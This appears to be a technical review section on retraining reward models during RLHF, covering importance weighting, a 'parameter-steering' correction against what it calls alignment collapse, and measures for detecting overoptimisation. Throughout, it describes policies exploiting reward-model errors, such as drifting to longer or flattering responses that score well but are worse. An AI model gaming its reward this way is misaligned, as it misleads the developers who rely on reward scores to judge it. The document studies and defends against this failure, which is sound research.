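Combining reward models worked less well than training on all the labels. With 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or weights did no better overall than using the newest model. With 160 million, using the mean or minimum score had by the fourth round come close to training on all the labels.

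Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked worst. After the policy overoptimised again in the second round, its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. It had lost much of its randomness, which makes it hard for a better reward to change its behaviour. Theorems about retraining assume that the policy can find the best response to each new reward regardless of its earlier training, but this result suggests that a real policy sometimes can't.

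Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. The researchers therefore rescaled learned and gold scores to mean zero and variance one, then measured the distance between the two distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy. This distance rose again in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point. The measure can also miss errors, because rescaling removes any uniform overestimate and a reward that ranks every response in exactly the wrong order can have the same distribution as the correct one.

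### Why old comparisons give the wrong fit

Ackermann and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to a mismatch in the data. A standard reward model is trained on responses from the original policy but later scores responses from a different one. If no reward in the model class matches the raters everywhere, the best fit depends on which responses the data contain. The old data then give an inconsistent estimate, meaning that it approaches the wrong value even with unlimited labels.

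In the earlier example with length as the only feature, the longer answer wins 70% of comparisons between short answers and 30% between long ones. Suppose the answers in each pair differ by one unit of length, and the original policy produces pairs of short answers 90% of the time and pairs of long answers otherwise. The longer answer then wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of comparisons, so the learner fits a reward of 0.66 per unit of length. If the new policy produces pairs of long answers 90% of the time, the longer answer wins only 34% of comparisons, and the right fit is −0.66 per unit.

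Importance weighting obtains the new fit from the old labels. It multiplies the loss on each comparison between responses A and B to prompt x by

w = π(A|x)π(B|x) / (π₁(A|x)π₁(B|x))

where π is the current policy and π₁ the one that wrote the responses. In the example, long pairs get a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and short pairs a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. The weighted win rate of the longer answer is then 34%, as it should be. The cost is precision, because a few heavily weighted labels now determine the result. In this example, 10,000 old labels are worth about 1,300 fresh ones.

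The importance-weighting formula leaves out the raters because their preference probabilities cancel between the numerator and denominator. This is valid only if raters would judge the old pairs the same way now. If they have grown used to the new policy's style, the weighting corrects for the change in responses but not for the change in how raters judge them.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted fit approaches the best possible loss on the current policy's responses as labels accumulate, provided that the labels are independent and no weight exceeds a bound W. The error bound is proportional to W, which is a serious problem for language models because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If the new policy makes each of the 100 tokens in a pair of responses 5% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131.

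In the language-model experiments, the researchers therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 131 into 1.005. They suggest that this roughly averages the probability ratios over tokens, but averaging over the 212 tokens of their longest chatbot pairs would need a power of about 0.005. The theorem covers the unmodified weights, whereas the experiments used weights that are often nearly equal.

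### How much the correction improved results

The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter reward model to label 278,496 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. They retrained the learned reward model after every 100,000 responses the policy generated in training. The table shows how often the gold model scored the final policy's response above a reference response.

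| Task and policy | Standard training | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% ± 2.7 | 73.6% ± 1.7 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, is also partly due to a weak baseline. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model, reached 64.8% with that model. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a single longer run, the win rate was 71.7% after three stages, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, so the gains had nearly levelled off. The method needed no new labels and about 19% more computing time.

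Reweighting explains less than half of the improvement. At each stage, the researchers also reset the reference policy in the KL penalty to the latest policy, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. In a separate test with one run per method, standard training reached 59.6%, updating the reference alone reached 67.5%, and the full three-stage method reached 71.7%. Updating the reference accounts for about two thirds of that gain. The remaining 4.2 points suggest that reweighting also helps, but repeated runs of the same method vary by two or three points.

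The clearest test of importance weighting used the full weights on a small two-dimensional problem. The reward network had only four hidden units, too few to fit the true reward everywhere. Standard training stalled, while weighted training came close to the optimum in three rounds.

### How the policy steers the next reward model

The policy also chooses, in effect, the data for the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues calculate what ordinary training misses when it ignores this influence. Let ω be the policy's parameters, θ the reward's, and J(ω, θ) the expected learned reward minus the KL penalty. Let θ̂(ω) be the reward that minimises the loss L(ω, θ) on data from policy ω. A policy that anticipates the retraining maximises

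F(ω) = J(ω, θ̂(ω))

Here the policy is the outer variable and the reward responds, the reverse of the reward-design problem discussed earlier. By the chain rule,

dF/dω = ∂J/∂ω + (∂J/∂θ)(dθ̂/dω)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward as fixed. The second is the parameter-steering term. To calculate it, we need to know how the fitted reward moves with the policy. The gradient of the loss is zero at every fit, so ∇_θL(ω, θ̂(ω)) = 0 for all ω. Differentiating this equation with respect to ω gives

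H(dθ̂/dω) + ∂(∇_θL)/∂ω = 0, so dθ̂/dω = −H⁻¹ ∂(∇_θL)/∂ω

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to θ.

The steering term works like a bonus or penalty on individual responses. If the reward model overestimates a response, producing it more often leads the next reward model to lower the estimate, which usually makes the term negative. An underestimated response usually gets a bonus. Standard RLHF drops the term. The policy can then keep exploiting the reward model's errors without retraining correcting them, a failure Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse.

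### A settled but bad equilibrium

A one-number example shows how this happens. Suppose the policy chooses a number q, such as response length, and the true utility is U(q) = 10 exp(−0.3(q − 2)²), which peaks at 10 when q = 2. The learned reward is linear, θq, and the policy maximizes this reward minus a penalty of 0.1q². For a given θ, its best choice is q = 5θ.

The policy chooses q = 2 only when θ = 0.4, but the learned reward is then 0.8, far below the true value of 10. The learner corrects this underestimate by raising θ, which pushes q past the optimum. With small reward steps, the process settles at q ≈ 3.96 and θ ≈ 0.79, where the learned reward and the true utility are both 3.14. The learned reward fits its data perfectly and the policy is optimal for that reward, so neither changes, even though the true utility is less than a third of its maximum.

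The ordinary gradient is zero at this point. The steering term is U′(q) − θ ≈ −4.50, so a policy that took it into account would reduce q and settle at q ≈ 1.94, with a true utility of 9.99. This works because the fitted reward equals the true utility of whatever the policy produces, so maximising the refitted reward maximises true utility minus the penalty. With comparisons, the labels determine only differences in reward, so this equality no longer holds in general and a foresighted policy could still miss the true optimum.

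Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for linear rewards in many dimensions. They assume that the policy responds optimally in every round, that the reward steps are small, and that the starting point and true utility meet certain conditions. Under these assumptions, the policy stays on the line set by the reward's initial weights, so random errors in the initial direction are permanent. The policy also settles beyond the best point on that line.

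### The correction in toy problems

The exact steering term requires inverting H, so Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation, which they call foresighted policy optimization. It replaces H with the identity matrix and considers only how training on a response changes that response's own reward. For squared error, the correction to each response's score is proportional to

−(r − U)‖∇_θr‖²

where r is the learned reward and U the true utility. This "relaxed" version penalises overestimates but requires the true utility. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from the change in the reward model's predictions between two successive updates. If training has just lowered the score of a response, the correction lowers it further.

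In the first toy problem, only three of 50 dimensions affected the true utility. Under standard training, the policy increasingly exploited the other 47 and its true utility fell, while the relaxed correction brought it close to the optimum. The second problem used a small neural network as the reward model and ran for 4,000 iterations with five random seeds. Standard training again stopped short of the optimum, and the relaxed correction again came close.

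The researchers then looked for simpler remedies in the second problem. Widening the network's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the collapse. Keeping more data helped only when the reward model kept the full history, which brought standard training close to the optimum. A memory of 500 samples, which covered the last 100 iterations at five new samples each, did not reliably prevent collapse. The four-round study also favoured keeping all the labels, so two quite different simulations support this recommendation.

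The derivation assumes strong convexity, but the neural-network problem isn't strongly convex. The researchers checked the curvature at 81 points along one run and found it negative in some direction at each. The approximate and exact formulas still gave similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports the approximation, but the exact formula may not describe how the reward model responds where the loss isn't convex.

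### The correction in Llama-3.2-1B

In the language-model test, each iteration used one prompt, and both models updated after every four prompts, for a total of 125 updates. Gauthier and colleagues compared the final policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
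|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed correction has a clear lead, but it used the simulated rater's preferences to choose among all eight candidate responses, whereas standard training used them only to train the reward model. The lookahead correction is the fairer comparison, and its advantage is small. The reported one-sided p-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. Both p-values reflect variation between questions, not between training runs, and each method had only one run.

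The simulated rater also limits what the experiment shows about alignment. It scored a response by how predictable the text was under a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, the same model the policy started from. Training therefore rewarded text that was likely under the original model, while the evaluation measured truthfulness. The comparison leaves out the original model, so we can't tell whether standard training made the answers less truthful or the corrections made them more truthful.

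### What the simulated labels leave out

Ackermann and colleagues use simulated raters without random noise in their main experiments, and Gauthier and colleagues train the reward model on exact preference probabilities. These experiments therefore don't show whether the remedies work when human errors are correlated.

Even a small correlation between labels could greatly increase the error in estimated preferences. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge one evenly matched pair in a round, and their shared instructions give any two labels a correlation of 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.02 ≈ 21, so the 1,000 labels give about as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error of the preference share rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points. If each round has its own independent shared error, combining four rounds halves the standard error to 3.6 points. Keeping old labels might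 then help more than the simulations suggest, but if the same error affects every round, combining them barely helps.

*WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on real conversations, but leaves updating them with new interactions to later work, describing it as a promising direction. Until someone runs such a loop with human labels, developers have to rely on measurements from their own pipelines.

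### Movement of the reward between rounds

Parameter drift is the change in the reward model's parameters from one round to the next. It directly shows whether a linear reward on fixed features is still changing. For a neural network, changes in the reward differences on a fixed set of response pairs are a better measure than changes in the weights.

The ratio of successive changes in the reward is more informative about how far it still has to move than the latest change alone. If the reward keeps moving in one direction and each change is a fraction m of the last, then after a change of size d it has dm/(1 − m) left to move. Changes of 0.40 and then 0.20 leave 0.20, while changes of 0.40 and then 0.36 leave 3.24.

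Sampling noise determines the smallest drift that can be measured. If each round's estimate of a reward gap has an independent standard error of 0.1, two rounds typically differ by about 0.14 even when the target hasn't moved. Low drift can also result from small steps, and it doesn't show that the limit is good, since drift is also zero at the bad equilibrium above.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest monitoring the steering term because it can remain large after ordinary training has settled, as in the example. They haven't tested whether this works as a warning. The calculation also depends on the labels, so if raters like flattery, a flattering policy would look close to its optimum.

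### Accuracy on fresh responses

Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons on which the reward model agrees with a label it hasn't trained on. A streaming learner can measure it without extra labels by recording its prediction before each update. The comparisons should come from the current policy. For each prompt, Asghari and colleagues' online algorithm shows a simulated rater two responses picked at random from 16 generated by the current policy. This suits the measurement because the reward model doesn't influence the choice of pair.

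A reward model can have high accuracy and still make a serious error. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it the worst choice, but the reward model scores it 5 points above the others, which all score about the same. If the model ranks every other pair correctly, its accuracy on pairs of the original policy's responses is 99.8%. With a KL weight of 0.5, the optimal policy then produces the flaw 96% of the time. Accuracy on pairs from this new policy is still about 92%, because most pairs contain two flawed responses and the flaw doesn't affect their order. But the reward model gets about 96% of pairs wrong when they compare a new response with an old one, so a developer should include such pairs in the test.

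Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of reward differences, which determines how strongly the policy reacts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports several accuracy measures alongside the true reward gained after policy training, so readers can check how well each measure predicts that gain. As with the flattery bonus, new labels from the same raters don't reveal those raters' bias.

### Learned reward against trusted reward

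A trusted reward comes from a source outside the training loop, like the anchor labels discussed earlier. If the learned reward rises while the trusted one falls, the policy is probably exploiting an error. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an answer key to check 25,600 responses per run as the policy changed. Its reward had an average calibration error of 0.074, versus 0.141 for a more conventional judge, and the gap between reward and truth stayed flat during training. Such checks are easy when answers are right or wrong, but take much more work for open-ended writing.

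When only comparisons are available, a developer can compare the policy's predicted win rate over a fixed set of reference responses with its win rate in expert judgments. If the reward model predicts that the policy wins 80% of the time and experts prefer it in 60% of 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of the expert figure is about 2.5 points, so the 20-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

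The trusted reward matters as well as its gap from the learned reward. At the bad equilibrium, both rewards are 3.14, so the gap is zero. But the trusted reward had been close to 10 earlier in training, and this decline is visible only in its history.

A change in response length is another warning sign of reward exploitation, and measuring it requires no labels. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which learns its reward from demonstrations, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens when the reward model stayed frozen. Longer responses can be better, so a change in length is a reason to collect trusted labels rather than proof of exploitation.

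These measurements can also determine when to retrain. One method in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) updates the reward model when tracking shows overoptimisation. Another fine-tunes it on fresh expert grades at fixed intervals, and the results were not very sensitive to the interval within a reasonable range. The expert is a model, so these results don't show how often to retrain with human labels.

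### Consistency on repeated items

Having raters judge the same pairs of responses in every round separates changes in the raters from changes in the responses. If 500 repeated answers match earlier ones 80% of the time in one round and 75% in the next, the difference is about 1.9 standard errors, assuming the answers are independent. That difference alone is weak evidence that the raters changed, but it is a reason to collect more repeats.

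The direction of the changes can reveal raters who are adapting to the model. If a rater's preferences are stable, random changes of mind are equally likely in both directions. If 100 of the 500 answers change and 65 of those move towards the response the current reward model prefers, that is three standard errors above the expected 50. The repeated items must stay out of training, or the reward model will tend to favour the original answers, which could hide the shift.

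Swapping the order of the responses tests for position bias at the same time. Ackermann and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 nano slightly favoured the first response, so in the evaluation they showed it each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as ties. Neither check detects a stable preference for flattery.
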